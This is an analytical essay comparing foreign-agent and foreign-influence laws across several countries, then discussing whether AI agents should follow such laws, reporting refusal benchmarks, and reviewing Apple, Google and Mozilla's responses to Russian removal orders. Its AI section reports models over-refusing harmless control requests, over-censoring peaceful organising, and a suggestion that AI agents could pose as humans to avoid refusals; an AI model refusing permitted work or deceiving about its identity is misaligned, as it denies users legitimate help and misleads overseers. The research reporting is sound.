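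FARA's label identifies a client, while Russia's applies to everything a person publishes. According to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2023)637*, the EU proposal opens with the aim of avoiding a "climate of distrust" around people who deal with foreign partners. The British scheme allows information to be withheld if publishing it could endanger someone, and the European Parliament wants a similar exception. A law can be strict without requiring a label, since India has none and its system is one of the strictest in the table.

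Bans on ordinary activity, such as Russia's ban on teaching by foreign agents, are the clearest warning sign, but some bans are easy to miss. If the Georgian authorities find a fault in an agent's registration statement, they notify the agent. Ten days later, under the Parliament of Georgia's English text, it is unlawful to act as an agent "whether or not an amended registration statement has been submitted in full compliance". FARA forbids the agent to continue only if she has not filed a corrected statement. The difference may be a translation error, but read literally, the Georgian text ends the agent's work over a paperwork fault even if she has corrected it.

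The EU text has a similar weakness. The Parliament would let member states suspend or withdraw a lobbyist's registration after serious or repeated breaches. Lobbyists would have to register before starting work, so a withdrawal could operate as a ban. The Parliament's other safeguards reduce the danger by requiring supervisory authorities to be independent and to warn lobbyists before punishing them.

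Who makes the first decision matters almost as much as the bans. An American who believes FARA does not apply to her can refuse to register, and the Justice Department then has to persuade a court. In Russia the government decides first, so a person who disagrees has to sue while already living under the restrictions.

A useful way to tell a repressive law from a disclosure rule is to ask whether people can avoid punishment by telling the truth on a form. In the United States and Britain they usually can, but a Georgian group that registers still risks prison if it accepts a foreign grant without the government's consent. Maximum prison terms are a poor guide because they are often the same. Georgia's 2025 Act, India's current law and FARA all set a maximum of five years. According to VinciWorks, the British scheme also has a five-year maximum for its enhanced tier, and two years for its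 political tier.

The last feature is whether the government can show a need. In a 2019 report on the funding of associations, the Venice Commission accepted that states may make groups report their funding to the authorities to prevent crimes such as money laundering, but it expected evidence of a concrete risk. It considered a duty to publish donors' identities justified only for political parties and paid lobbyists. By that standard, Hungary's 2017 law and Georgia's 2024 law went too far even without any bans, while the EU proposal stays close to the cases the Commission accepts.

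Governments with better-drafted laws can also argue from weak evidence. The European Parliament's page on the directive mentions a survey in which 81 per cent of EU citizens called covert foreign interference a serious problem. The survey measures public concern rather than how much interference occurs. The Qatar allegations are better evidence that the directive addresses a real problem, though a person taking covert bribes would be unlikely to register.

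### An election monitor with a foreign grant

Suppose that each country in the table has a domestic election monitor that receives 25 per cent of its budget from a private foundation in Switzerland. The group decides for itself which polling stations to observe, and after each election it publishes a report that recommends changes to the voting rules.

In Russia, the Justice Ministry could list an election-monitoring group with a Swiss foundation's grant as a foreign agent at any time. The law treats election monitoring as political activity, and the size of the grant does not matter, as the listing of Golos showed. Refusing the grant would not reliably protect the group, because contact with the foundation might count as "influence". Once listed, the group would have to label its reports and could not hold a public event to present them. Its staff could be barred from election commissions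 if the ministry listed them individually.

The Georgian monitor would have to register under the 2024 law because its share of foreign funding is above 20 per cent. If it cut the Swiss share to 19 per cent, it would no longer have to register, even if it observed elections exactly as before. The 2025 Act is harder to apply. Recommending changes to voting rules is certainly political activity, and the foundation counts as a foreign principal. But the funding clause covers people whose activities a foreign principal finances "in whole or in major part", and a quarter of the budget is hardly a major part. An official could reply that the relevant activity was the election-day project, nearly all of which the foundation had paid for. Even then, the monitor might be exempt because its work does not mainly serve a foreign country.

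None of this would save the grant, because the foundation would still need the consent of a government that has already refused British money for election monitoring.

An Indian monitor would need a certificate or permission before the money arrived. Its work would then have to fit the list of permitted activities from June 2026, which rights groups read as leaving no room for policy research or campaigning. Counting irregularities might be acceptable if the group presented it as civic education, but recommending a new voting law probably would not. Under the Hungarian law, the monitor would have had to register if its yearly budget was above 28.8 million forints, or about 92,000 euros. It could still have observed elections, but under a label that encouraged voters to distrust its findings.

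FARA would apply to an American monitor only if it worked for the foundation in one of the ways the Act lists, for example by lobbying for a particular reform at the foundation's request. Even then, the monitor could argue that its work on American elections mainly serves American interests. The British and Australian monitors would ordinarily have nothing to register, because a private foundation that acts independently is not a foreign power. The EU proposal would cover the foundation only if its actions were attributable to a foreign government, for example because that government controlled it.

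Now suppose that the Swiss government, rather than the foundation, gave the grant, on condition that the monitor campaigned for electronic voting. The monitor would have to register in Britain, and probably also in Australia and under the EU proposal. The change of donor would not affect whether Russia's current law, Georgia's 2024 law, India's Act or Hungary's 2017 law applied. Changing the donor is a quick test for any bill. If a bill's sponsor says it concerns influence by foreign governments, whether it applies should depend on whether a foreign government is involved.

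### Where the comparison can mislead

A law can have very different effects from one year to the next even if its text stays the same. Saul Ewing's *The Foreign Agents Registration Act* (2026), an annual review by an American law firm, describes how Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the government's Foreign Influence Task Force in 2025, partly to end "abuses of prosecutorial discretion". Comparing statutes would not have revealed the retreat from criminal cases that followed or the 2026 warning to protesters.

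A hostile official could also misuse a well-drafted scheme. Under the draft guidance for the British scheme, the UK Home Office can send information notices to people it believes are party to an arrangement they should have registered. A minister who disliked an election monitor could repeatedly demand its correspondence with foreign donors. Georgia's Anti-Corruption Bureau did much the same under Georgian law. The British monitor would win any case about whether it had to register, but would have to pay a lawyer each time. A narrow definition limits how many people an official can punish, but gives less protection against the cost of an investigation.

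A broadly worded law is less dangerous under independent courts than under compliant ones. India's Supreme Court narrowed the rules on "political" organisations, and Angola's Constitutional Court struck down parts of a law within months. But broad wording is still dangerous, because courts usually act after the damage is done, as they did for Du Bois's Peace Information Center.

Critics say that even the narrow schemes discourage lawful work. The Balkan Civil Society Development Network's *Transparency without stigmatisation* warns that the EU text's vague definitions, and new terms like "third-country sponsor", leave room for misuse when member states write it into national law. The member states' position increases that risk. The Brussels Times' *EU sets path for lobbying transparency, targets non-EU influence campaigns* reports that governments could set their own penalties and, under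 certain conditions, keep or add national measures. One condition is that extra measures must not arbitrarily restrict particular entities, but a government like Orbán's would have spent years disputing the meaning of "arbitrarily".

The Balkan network also fears that governments in the Western Balkans and Turkey will present the directive as EU support for foreign-agent laws. Georgia's ruling party has already used the draft this way. But even if the EU abandoned the directive, such governments could still cite FARA. A better alternative, which Human Rights Watch reports many civil society groups and EU states prefer, is a register of everyone who tries to influence decision-makers, whether their money is foreign or domestic. Such a register would not imply that foreign money is suspect in itself, and it would also cover a domestic oil company that finances a think tank.

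The small number of British registrations could support either side. The public register had 11 entries on 5 March 2026, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Foreign Influence Registration Scheme* (2026). He would not say how many more the Home Office had kept unpublished. Perhaps few people in Britain lobby for foreign states, or those who do are hiding it. Some charities may have turned down conditional grants to avoid the question of whether to register. The Australian committee also found few registrations and concluded that its scheme was missing the people it should expose. Neither register could show whether anyone had dropped a lawful project out of caution.

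### What an AI can learn from the text

An AI system with an accurate copy of a law can check most of the table, including what triggers registration, which organisations are exempt, what a registered group may no longer do, and whether a court has to approve anything first. It can test whether the law's definitions cover the election monitor, then repeat the test with a different donor. It would also be good at catching details that a tired reader misses, such as Georgia's ten-day clause, although it should check the Georgian original before calling that clause a ban.

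Some features seem possible to judge from a law's text but depend on the country. A statute can describe an agency as independent even though the prime minister chooses its head. The word "agent" is neutral in an American contract but not on a Russian register, and that difference would not show in a translation.

For a judgement about how a law works in practice, the AI needs facts that the statute does not contain:

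- whom officials have listed, inspected or prosecuted, and which similar groups they left alone;
- how often people have won in court, and whether they were still operating when they won;
- which other laws apply to the same groups, such as a consent rule for grants;
- whether groups can raise enough money at home to refuse foreign funding.

Identically worded laws can have different effects depending on how much domestic funding is available. OBCT's *The real problem with 'foreign agent' laws isn't foreign funding* (2026), an article from an Italian research centre on the Balkans and the Caucasus, argues that the lack of domestic funding is the deeper threat to civil society. A 20 per cent threshold for foreign funding would affect a few specialised groups in a country with many local donors, but most of the independent sector in a country with none.

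Canada's foreign influence registry can so far be judged mainly on its text. It opened on 4 August 2026 for people who act with a foreign principal to influence political or governmental processes, according to the Government of Canada's *Registry of foreign influence activities*. They should register within 14 days, and those with older arrangements had until 3 October, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Federal government launches foreign influence public registry*. An AI could say that the law belongs on the disclosure side of the table because its trigger is an arrangement with a foreign principal rather than money. It could not yet say much about enforcement, because the registry has been open for only four months. If a user asked whether the law was harmless, the AI should give both parts of that answer.

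## Should an AI obey such laws? Proposals, developers' rules and tests of models

An AI that finds a foreign-agent law repressive still has to decide whether to follow it. Legal scholars and AI developers have proposed several answers. Georgia's law on grants is a hard test for these proposals because it carries prison sentences and parliament followed its own procedures in passing it. Suppose Georgia's State Audit Office uses an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, to look for groups that have taken foreign grants without the government's consent. An election-monitoring group in Tbilisi uses another agent to keep its accounts, and a Norwegian foundation has just offered the group a grant that the government has not approved.

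### Refusing illegal orders

The best-known proposal is *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), an article by four legal scholars. They argue that AI agents should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law, and refuse to take illegal actions for them. They call an agent without this limit an "AI henchman". They most want the requirement in government, where agents might one day issue subpoenas, read tax records or decide who receives benefits.

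Their reason is that the usual checks on officials would not work on software. A prison warden who illegally withholds a prisoner's medicine can be sued. If an AI warden did the same by deceiving the medical staff, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because American civil-rights law allows such suits only against a "person" and the state itself may be immune. A would-be dictator also needs soldiers, police and civil servants to cooperate, and some may refuse, but obedient AI agents would remove that obstacle.

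In the Georgian example, however, the proposal restrains the wrong side. The Audit Office's search is lawful under Georgian law, so its agent has no legal ground to refuse to carry it out. The monitor's agent would have to refuse the grant, because accepting it without consent is a crime. The scholars describe a would-be dictator who gives unlawful orders, but the governments of Russia, Georgia and Hungary usually changed the law first.

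The proposal would still prevent some abuses. Hungary's Media Council decided on Klubrádió's frequency long after the legal deadline, and the Philippine SEC confirmed Rappler's closure without a hearing. An agent that followed procedural law would have objected in both cases. It would also refuse to invent a fault in a group's accounts if an official asked it to.

### Which laws, and whose reading of them

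O'Keefe and colleagues do not insist that agents obey every law. They mention "core parts of constitutional and criminal law" and leave the full list for later research, noting that it matters much more that an agent refrains from murder than from jaywalking. Filing a registration form late looks closer to jaywalking. But in March 2026 Georgia's parliament set a sentence of up to six years in prison for using an unapproved grant, which puts it under criminal law, as theft is. If the list included all criminal law, any parliament could add a rule to it by attaching a prison term. "Core" would have to exclude such rules, and someone would have to judge which crimes are serious wrongs.

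Constitutional law is also on the list, and an agent might conclude that the grants law violates a constitutional right to form associations. O'Keefe and colleagues consider two ways it could decide. It could interpret the legal texts itself, but it might then reach "radically unorthodox legal conclusions" and threaten the stability of the legal order by acting on them. Or it could predict how a court would rule, which ties its decisions to a human authority.

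Predicting how courts will rule is a poor way to decide what is legal where the government influences the courts. Dozens of Georgian groups challenged the authorities' demands for their records and all lost, so an agent that learned from those cases would expect the state to win. The scholars say an agent should not reason that an act is legal because a judge is easy to bribe, but they do not say whether this also applies to a judge whom the ruling party chose for loyalty. If it does, the agent would have to decide which judges are independent, which is a political judgement that many people would contest. Otherwise, the agent would treat political control of the courts as a fact about what the law permits.

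The result also depends on which court's ruling the agent predicts. The European Court of Human Rights condemned Russia's law in *Ecodefence*, partly because its terms were vague, and Georgia's definition of political activity is similarly broad. An agent predicting that court's ruling would therefore have good reason to expect the monitor to win, while one predicting a Georgian court's ruling would expect it to lose.

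Two of the article's open questions matter more under an autocratic government. One is whether agents in the executive branch could refuse to follow a legal interpretation the president had issued for it. If they could not, the Audit Office's agent would have to follow the Office's own reading of "political issue". The other is how to prevent a single judge from changing the behaviour of every law-following agent at once. The scholars suggest panels of judges drawn at random from the whole country. That would help against one eccentric judge, but not much against a governing party that had appointed most of the country's judges.

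### Obeying a law and enforcing it

O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report on a meeting of more than forty scholars in Cambridge and define law-following as refusing illegal orders and refusing to use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. This definition does not require an agent to look for offences or report them. If the monitor's director tells a chatbot that her group has already spent an unapproved grant, the chatbot has no duty under it to inform the Audit Office.

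*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026), a legal scholar's article on the roles AI agents may take, helps to explain the difference. An agent can be a subject of law, which must comply with it, or a consumer of law, which uses contracts and courts for its own tasks. It can also produce or enforce law. The proposal for law-following AI concerns agents as subjects, but the Audit Office's agent enforces the grants law because its employer tells it to. A developer could decline to supply agents for this work without making its product less law-abiding, unless another law required it to supply them.

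The distinction between obeying a law and enforcing it is weaker where the law orders third parties to act. Russian media must label every foreign agent they mention, and Russian banks will soon have to hand over foreign agents' account data on request. An AI that edits a Russian news site can comply only by adding the label. Foreign-agent laws rely heavily on such duties, so a promise that an AI will obey the law but not enforce it would give little protection to many of the people these laws affect.

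An AI that automatically obeys a law can also apply it more widely than the state does. Participants at the workshop compared this to perfect enforcement, which people resent even when they approve of the law, as with traffic rules. Rules that officials rarely apply could start to affect everyone, which legislators never intended. Russia's Justice Ministry uses its broad law against only a small share of the people the law covers, but an assistant that applied the text strictly would tell most Russian bloggers who read foreign columnists to register.

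O'Keefe and colleagues count it as a benefit that law-following agents would need less policing. But resistance to Georgia's 2024 law depended on people who were willing to break it. Most groups with foreign funding openly refused to register, and the government admitted in 2025 that the law had failed. If software had run the groups' accounts and correspondence and had stopped working for unregistered groups, many of them would probably have given in. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that legal systems may need some disobedience to develop, and they have not settled how strictly an agent should obey.

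### Following only legitimate law

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys a wider field that studies how AI systems can use legal rules, methods of interpretation and institutions as a guide. It describes compliance with law as a "critical lower bound" that other approaches should complement. On this view, an AI that declines some lawful requests is still legally aligned. The Audit Office's agent could refuse on ethical grounds to search for unapproved grants. This would not help the monitor, because its own agent still could not lawfully accept the money.

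The monitor would be better off if the statute did not count as law that an AI should follow. The survey offers some support for that, because it credits law with special authority on the condition that legitimate institutions make it in a democracy under the rule of law. It also calls for lawmakers to act openly and let the public take part, and for officials to give reasons for their decisions. It describes the rule of law as requiring rules that are public, equally applied and not arbitrary.

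Russia's system falls far short of these conditions. Georgia's and India's are harder to judge. Georgia's parliament followed the constitutional steps in 2024, but a year later it passed its copy of FARA without public consultation, and officials don't have to give detailed reasons for refusing a grant. India's Home Ministry wrote the Rules of June 2026 without a vote in parliament and can let a certificate lapse without a hearing. But India has competitive elections, and its Supreme Court has twice interpreted restrictions on foreign funding narrowly. Legitimacy is a matter of degree and can vary between provisions, so an instruction to follow only legitimate law would be least clear in the countries where an AI most needed guidance.

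Letting the AI decide for itself would also be dangerous, because a widely used system that ignored laws it considered illegitimate would make that choice for millions of people, using criteria that a private company had trained into it. People also disagree about what is legitimate. In Hungary, Orbán's critics considered many of his laws illegitimate, and some of his supporters now say the same about the new government's removal of the president. An AI that picked a side in every such dispute would hold the kind of unaccountable power that following the law is supposed to prevent.

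Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, doubts that law avoids these disputes, because laws can embody the biases of dominant groups and the laws of different countries conflict. She also asks whether an AI should follow a law's letter or its spirit. A system that follows the letter may find a technically legal way to defeat the law's purpose. To follow the spirit, it has to work out that purpose, which takes the same moral and social reasoning that supporters of law-following hoped to avoid.

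Applying a foreign-agent law literally often protects its targets, such as a Georgian group that keeps its share of foreign funding just under the threshold. Enforcing the law's spirit is much more dangerous, because its real purpose may differ from the official one. The European Court of Human Rights concluded that Russia's legislation was meant to punish and intimidate. An AI enforcing that legislation would do more harm if it correctly inferred this aim and tried to serve it than if it only applied the text.

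### Human rights as a backstop

An AI could also rely on the decisions of human-rights courts, a standard with the advantage of being public and set by someone other than the developer. Kolt and colleagues include international law among the kinds of law a system might follow, though they expect difficulties in building human-rights concepts into AI.

It would settle some of the cases here. The Strasbourg court has ruled against Russia's foreign-agent laws twice, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Hungary's 2017 law on NGOs. It would give less certainty in Georgia, where the Strasbourg cases are still open and the Venice Commission, which called for the consent rule to be repealed or revised, can only advise. India is not subject to any regional human-rights court, and its own Supreme Court has held that nobody has a fundamental right to receive foreign donations.

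If a court that binds the state has found that a law violates human rights, an AI agent working for that state has a strong reason to stop applying it. Before any ruling, the agent can at least tell the official that the law probably conflicts with the state's treaty obligations. A private group cannot safely rely on such a ruling, since Russian prosecutors still bring cases under laws that the European Court of Human Rights has condemned. An AI advising the group would have to explain both the ruling and the penalties the group could still face.

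All this assumes that it is clear which country's law applies. Kolt and colleagues list several possibilities, including the country where the system runs, where its developer or user is, and where the people it affects are. A Russian journalist in Berlin who is on Moscow's register of foreign agents might use an American company's assistant to write for readers in Russia. German, American and Russian law could each apply. If the assistant followed every law with some connection to the work, it would add Russia's foreign-agent label to articles written in Germany, and the most restrictive government would set the rules for people outside its borders.

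### What developers tell their models

AI companies already give their models rules on law. Kolt and colleagues report that OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, requires them to comply with applicable law and ranks competing instructions in a "chain of command". Anthropic's original constitution for its Claude models included principles based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The revised constitution, from January 2026, does not include them in that form. Kolt and colleagues say it still draws on legal principles and puts more emphasis on explaining how to resolve conflicts between values.

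The companies also have rules on power. According to a brief summary in *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic does not want its models to help concentrate power illegitimately, and OpenAI does not want its own to erode civic participation.

OpenAI's two aims are compatible in the case of the Audit Office's request. Searching for unapproved grants would weaken civic groups, and a model could refuse without breaking any law, so refusing could satisfy both aims. The aims conflict over the monitor's request, because accepting the grant is a crime but turning it down leaves an election without one of its observers. A model would probably put the law first there, if only because its user could go to prison.

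Anthropic's rule depends on the word "illegitimately". If the word meant only "illegally", the rule would add little to an instruction to obey the law, so it must cover some lawful uses of power. The features that separate repressive laws from disclosure rules would help the model recognise these uses, particularly whether officials can act before a court has ruled and whether honest disclosure is enough to avoid punishment.

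An AI might never apply even a good definition, because a request can look like routine clerical work. An official may ask whether a group filed its annual report on time, and nothing in that question suggests a seizure of power. As with the Doğan tax files, the harm may lie in the choice of whom to check, which a single file does not show.

### Tests of models

PowerBench measures how often models refuse to help people gain power or take it from others. Martorell and colleagues wrote 576 requests of three kinds. In self-empowerment requests, the user gains power at nobody's expense. In disempowerment requests, the user wants to reduce someone else's power without gaining any. In power grabs, the user takes power from another party, for instance by obtaining a licence that a competitor holds. They added 192 control requests that shift no power but that a cautious model might decline, such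 as writing dark fiction or explaining how a type of scam works.

They sent all 768 requests to 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones. Another model graded the answers, counting an answer as a refusal only if it contained nothing useful.

| Kind of request | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Self-empowerment | 3.1% |
| Disempowerment | 14.5% |
| Power grab, all | 23.6% |
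| Power grab against an individual | 13.8% |
| Power grab against a society | 41.3% |
| Control | 20.3% |

Every model refused power grabs more often than disempowerment, and disempowerment more often than self-empowerment. The refusal rate for power grabs was higher than the other two rates added together, so the models seem to react to something in the combination of self-empowerment and disempowerment. They also refused requests set in government more often than average. But even when a whole society stood to lose power, they gave at least some help in well over half of cases. Refusal rates for power-shifting requests ranged from 1 per cent to about 35 per cent depending on the model, so an official refused by one model could try another.

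These figures are weak evidence of what the same models would do with a foreign-agent law. The researchers deliberately left out how the user would gain power, and a statute is one way to gain it. They also used no illegal or harmful methods and named no real places. A minister would probably ask for help with transparency, which sounds more like routine administration than a power grab, so the 3.1 per cent rate for harmless ambitions may be a better guide to how the models would respond to him than the 41.3 per cent.

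Other limits make the results hard to apply to deployed systems. The researchers switched off the models' reasoning, the step-by-step working that many models produce before answering. In a preliminary check on eight models, reasoning lowered refusal on average. Each request was a single message, so the test does not show what an official could obtain by persisting. The eight languages included Spanish and Hindi, but not Russian, Georgian or Hungarian. The omission could matter because individual models refused much more in some languages than in others, although these differences largely cancelled out across models.

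When the user claimed to be an AI agent, the odds of refusal roughly doubled for all three kinds of power-shifting request. A model might therefore refuse a request from a ministry's AI agent more often than one from a human official. Martorell and colleagues point out that this could also give agents a reason to pose as humans.

*Blind Refusal* (2026) is closer to the monitor's side of the problem. It tested whether models help users get round rules that are unjust, absurd or illegitimate. Across 19,430 cases the models gave usable advice 24.6 per cent of the time, against 4.2 per cent in control cases. They helped most often when the body that had made the rule lacked the authority to do so, but even then in only 32.9 per cent of cases. When they did not give usable advice, they refused outright or offered sympathy, general information or a referral to legal channels.

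Caution about dangerous information doesn't explain this, since the models still refused 59.6 per cent of requests that posed no separate safety concern. Referring users to legal channels is often good advice. It would have been in Angola, where the Constitutional Court struck down parts of the NGO law within months, but it would do little for a user in Russia, where groups on the register have rarely won in court.

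PowerBench included twelve Chinese models but did not test whether they refuse the kinds of political request that China's government restricts. China's 2023 rules for generative AI require providers to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, looked for these refusals in ten models from the United States, China and the open-weight community, whose models anyone can download. The researchers changed only the country each request concerned. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the country was China than when it was a foreign or fictional one.

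The researchers then varied whether a request criticised the government and whether it would help people act together. Refusal depended more on collective action than on criticism, and Chinese models also resisted requests to organise peaceful rallies in support of the government. Research on Chinese censorship had similarly found that officials tolerate much criticism but suppress posts that could bring people together. NGOs mostly organise people, so a model with this tendency would obstruct ordinary work such as planning a meeting, even if it would discuss the law.

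The models also censored less precisely than the state. They refused some criticism that had no organising purpose, although they could distinguish it from criticism that did. Liu and colleagues suggest that a state gains something from tolerating complaints, because they reveal local problems, while a developer gains nothing and risks a penalty. This over-compliance is harder to detect in a chatbot than on a social network, because researchers can count deleted posts, but usually only the user sees a refusal.

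The study does not show that China's regulations cause these refusals, because Chinese models also differ from others in their training data and design, and the researchers say their comparison cannot separate these influences. It is still the closest available evidence of how AI might behave when its developers must obey a repressive law. The bias toward protecting China also appeared in open-weight models, so it can affect users who are not bound by Chinese law.

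None of these studies was designed to measure how a model treats a real foreign-agent statute, or whether it helps the ministry more readily than the group the ministry is investigating. Researchers could test this by giving a model the Russian, Georgian and British laws compared here and having an official, a bank clerk and an NGO's director each ask for help with them. If the model helped the official apply all three laws but refused to explain to the director which exemptions she could claim, it would be favouring the state, even though neither request involved breaking the law. Researchers could then replace the foreign government in the British case with a private foundation and check whether the model correctly said that the duty to register no longer applied.

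## Technology companies and Russia's labelling and removal orders

Apple already applies a version of the rule that an AI should obey the law of each country where it works. According to its *2025 App Store Transparency Report*, apps must follow local law, and when a government demands a removal, Apple removes the app from its store in that country only. Apple removed 2,045 apps worldwide on this basis in 2025, 1,213 of them in Russia. Google, Mozilla and the American-funded broadcaster Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty (RFE/RL) also faced Russian demands, and each responded differently.

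### What Russian law requires of platforms

Russia's labelling rules apply mainly to foreign agents and the media outlets that mention them. Platforms become involved when Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator, orders them to remove something. *Violation of Big Tech's free speech rights by Russia* (McGonagle, 2025) reports that in December 2020 Russia created offences that allow heavy fines on platforms that ignore such orders. A law of July 2021 requires foreign platforms with more than 500,000 daily users in Russia to open an office there, which gives the authorities employees they can threaten and bank accounts they can seize.

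Russia also restricts virtual private networks (VPNs), which can open blocked websites by sending a user's traffic through a server elsewhere. Since 2017 it has barred VPN services from giving access to banned sites. Human Rights Watch reports that sharing information on how to get round the blocks has also been illegal since March 2024. Using a VPN is still legal, so the regulator puts pressure on the companies that distribute VPNs.

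RFE/RL refused to use the label. Its Russian Service was fined more than 16 million euros, the most of any applicant in *Kobaliya*, the European Court of Human Rights' 2024 judgment on foreign-agent laws. The authorities then seized its bank accounts and, after the invasion of Ukraine, blocked its websites, according to RFE/RL's *European Court Says Russia's 'Foreign Agent' Law Violates Human Rights*. The Court ordered Russia to pay the service 950,000 euros in damages and 60,000 euros in costs. RFE/RL is unlikely to receive the money, because Russia does not carry out judgments that became final after 15 March 2022, according to The Record.

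### The Smart Voting app, September 2021

Before Russia's 2021 parliamentary election, the opposition leader Alexei Navalny's team released an app called Smart Voting, which told people which candidate in their district had the best chance of beating the ruling party. Roskomnadzor ordered Apple and Google to disable it on 19 August, citing its links to Navalny's outlawed Anti-Corruption Foundation, according to Meduza (2021). The companies left it up for four weeks. On 16 September the regulator threatened them with fines, and their representatives could not tell a commission of the upper house of parliament what the companies would do, according to Interfax's *Smart Voting app removed from Google Play and App Store* (2021). Both removed the app the next day, as voting began. Google also restricted YouTube videos and Google Docs that listed the recommended candidates.

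A person close to Google said that officials had threatened to imprison its local employees, according to Fortune (2021). Sources told The New York Times that the officials had named particular people. Navalny wrote from prison that the companies had become Putin's "accomplices", according to The Moscow Times' *Navalny Accuses Google, Apple of Becoming Putin's 'Accomplices'* (2021). The writers' organisation PEN America mainly blamed the officials who made the threats.

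If the threats were real, Google had a strong reason to give in, since an employer should not ask its staff to go to prison over an app. But neither company immediately explained its decision publicly. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called it "compliance with legal requirements". An explanation might have put the employees in more danger, but without one the public heard that the companies had a legal duty, and heard about coercion only through rumours.

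### Apple's removals since 2022

Apple removed seven apps in Russia at the government's request in 2022, 12 in 2023, 171 in 2024 and 1,213 in 2025. For 182 of the 190 apps removed in the first three years, Roskomnadzor cited the same law on blocking websites. The law's grounds for blocking include incitement to terrorism and spreading material from an "undesirable organisation", according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Apple reveals it bowed to Kremlin pressure to remove 190 apps* (2026). Apple does not name the apps in its reports, but Meduza (2026) reports that the investigative outlet iStories believes most of those removed in 2025 were VPNs.

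The VPN removals became public in July 2024, when Russian media reported that Apple had removed 25 apps. Developers published notices in which Apple told them that their apps included content "illegal in Russia". By 18 September the monitoring group GreatFire had counted 98 unavailable VPN apps, nearly 60 of which had disappeared since early July without announcement, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe (2024). This looks like over-compliance, but Apple's own total for 2024 is large enough to include all 98. The regulator may have issued many unannounced orders, and developers may have withdrawn some apps themselves.

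That autumn Apple removed several RFE/RL apps, including those for its Russian-language channel Current Time on 18 October and its Russian service in mid-November. Apple told RFE/RL that the apps contained material from an undesirable organisation, a label Russia had given RFE/RL in February. CPJ urged Apple to restore two of the apps in *Apple removes US-funded news app from its Russia store* (2024). Apple also reportedly hid episodes of podcasts by the BBC's Russian service, Echo of Moscow and The Insider.

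Apple told Human Rights Watch that it might no longer be able to operate an App Store in Russia if it disobeyed lawful orders. It added that the US government had encouraged companies to keep communications services available to Russians. The press-freedom group RSF (2024) replied that obeying an authoritarian state's illegal orders casts doubt on the commitment to freedom of information in Apple's human-rights policy.

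In March 2026 Apple removed several more apps, including v2RayTun and Streisand, from its Russian App Store. RTVI's *«По требованию РКН»: Apple удалила популярные VPN-клиенты из российского App Store* reports that no court decision against them had been published and that they only route traffic through settings users add themselves. Apple's letter to one developer cited the regulator's demand. In effect, the company treats the regulator's claim that something is illegal as sufficient proof.

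Apple also follows local law in the United States. In early 2025 it removed 39 apps made by ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, under an American law on apps controlled by foreign adversaries, and restored them after an executive order. Applying the same rule to Russia and the United States is a point in Apple's favour, but the rule takes no account of whether a law protects a country from a foreign government or a government from its critics.

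In June 2026 Apple removed Max, a state-backed messenger, from the App Store and cut off its notifications, according to The Moscow Times' *Apple Removes Kremlin-Backed Messaging App Max From App Store* (2026). Three weeks later it removed the apps of VK, a social media company that the Kremlin also favours. VK protested that it had never been under sanctions. Maruccia, in *Apple pulled VK's apps in Russia without warning*, reports that Peskov asked Apple to explain and advised Russians to switch to Android phones.

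### Mozilla and Google

In early June 2024 Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, withdrew five add-ons in Russia at Roskomnadzor's request. Some of them were designed specifically to get round censorship. Five days later Mozilla announced that it would restore all five. It explained that it had withdrawn the add-ons while weighing the regulatory environment and the risk to its community and staff, and was restoring them because its principles require the internet to be open to everyone. Human Rights Watch's account, from six months later, mentions no penalty.

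Google refuses most Russian orders to remove apps. Between 12 March and 1 April 2025, Roskomnadzor ordered it to remove 212 VPNs and similar tools from its Play Store, and only six later became unavailable, according to TechRadar's *Russia demands over 200 VPNs are removed from the Play Store*. The regulator targeted another 233 apps in March 2026. A Moscow court has fined Google 22.8 million roubles (298,000 dollars) over six VPN listings, according to Tom's Guide's *Google fined 22.8 million rubles for VPN distribution*.

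Google's search engine has been much more compliant. TorrentFreak's *Google Reveals Surge in Questionable Removal Requests From Russian Government* reports that Roskomnadzor asked Google to delist 682,612 addresses under the 2017 law on VPNs in the first half of 2022, and that Google delisted most of them. One possible reason is that a delisted page stays online, while a removed app is hard to replace. Google did not answer Human Rights Watch's questions.

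YouTube, which Google owns, has obeyed some of Russia's orders and refused others. From early 2024 it blocked several videos about avoiding military service, one of which had 313,000 views, according to Agentstvo's *YouTube has begun blocking opposition content* (2024). In May it warned OVD-Info that Google might have to block its channel *Kak Teper?* ("What Now?"). The regulator's complaint was about a foreign agent's reporting duties rather than any of the videos, according to OVD-Info's *Open letter to YouTube and Google* (2024). After press coverage, YouTube unblocked at least three of the videos about military service, but they no longer appeared in its search results in Russia.

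A creator whose video is online but missing from search may never learn that YouTube has restricted it. If Roskomnadzor asked only for the videos to be blocked, hiding them from search is stronger evidence of over-compliance than the VPN count.

Google's other refusals brought much larger fines, totalling about 500 million dollars, according to Courthouse News' *Google wins free speech case over massive Russian fines and takedown orders* (2025). The European Court of Human Rights ruled on the penalties on 8 July 2025 in *Google LLC and Others v. Russia*. It found that those for leaving up political content had no legitimate aim and were disproportionate, and that Russian courts had based fines on the revenues of unrelated affiliates without justification, according to PILA's *ECHR Finds Russia Violated Google’s Right to Freedom of Expression* (2025).

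The case also concerned Tsargrad, a television channel whose owner was under American and EU sanctions. Russian courts penalised Google for not restoring the channel's income from YouTube, although Google could have faced penalties in the United States for paying a sanctioned owner. Like the Georgian disability-rights group, Google may have been unable to obey one law without breaking another. The European Court found that forcing a company to host content against its will also interferes with its freedom of expression.

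### Is compliance worth it?

Companies defend compliance mainly as a way to protect staff and keep the service available. Threats to staff mattered most in 2021, when Google still had an office in Russia. In 2022 the authorities seized a billion roubles from its accounts and searched the office. Google then announced the bankruptcy of its Russian subsidiary and stopped advertising and monetisation for Russians. It now has less in Russia to seize, so it can probably refuse orders more easily.

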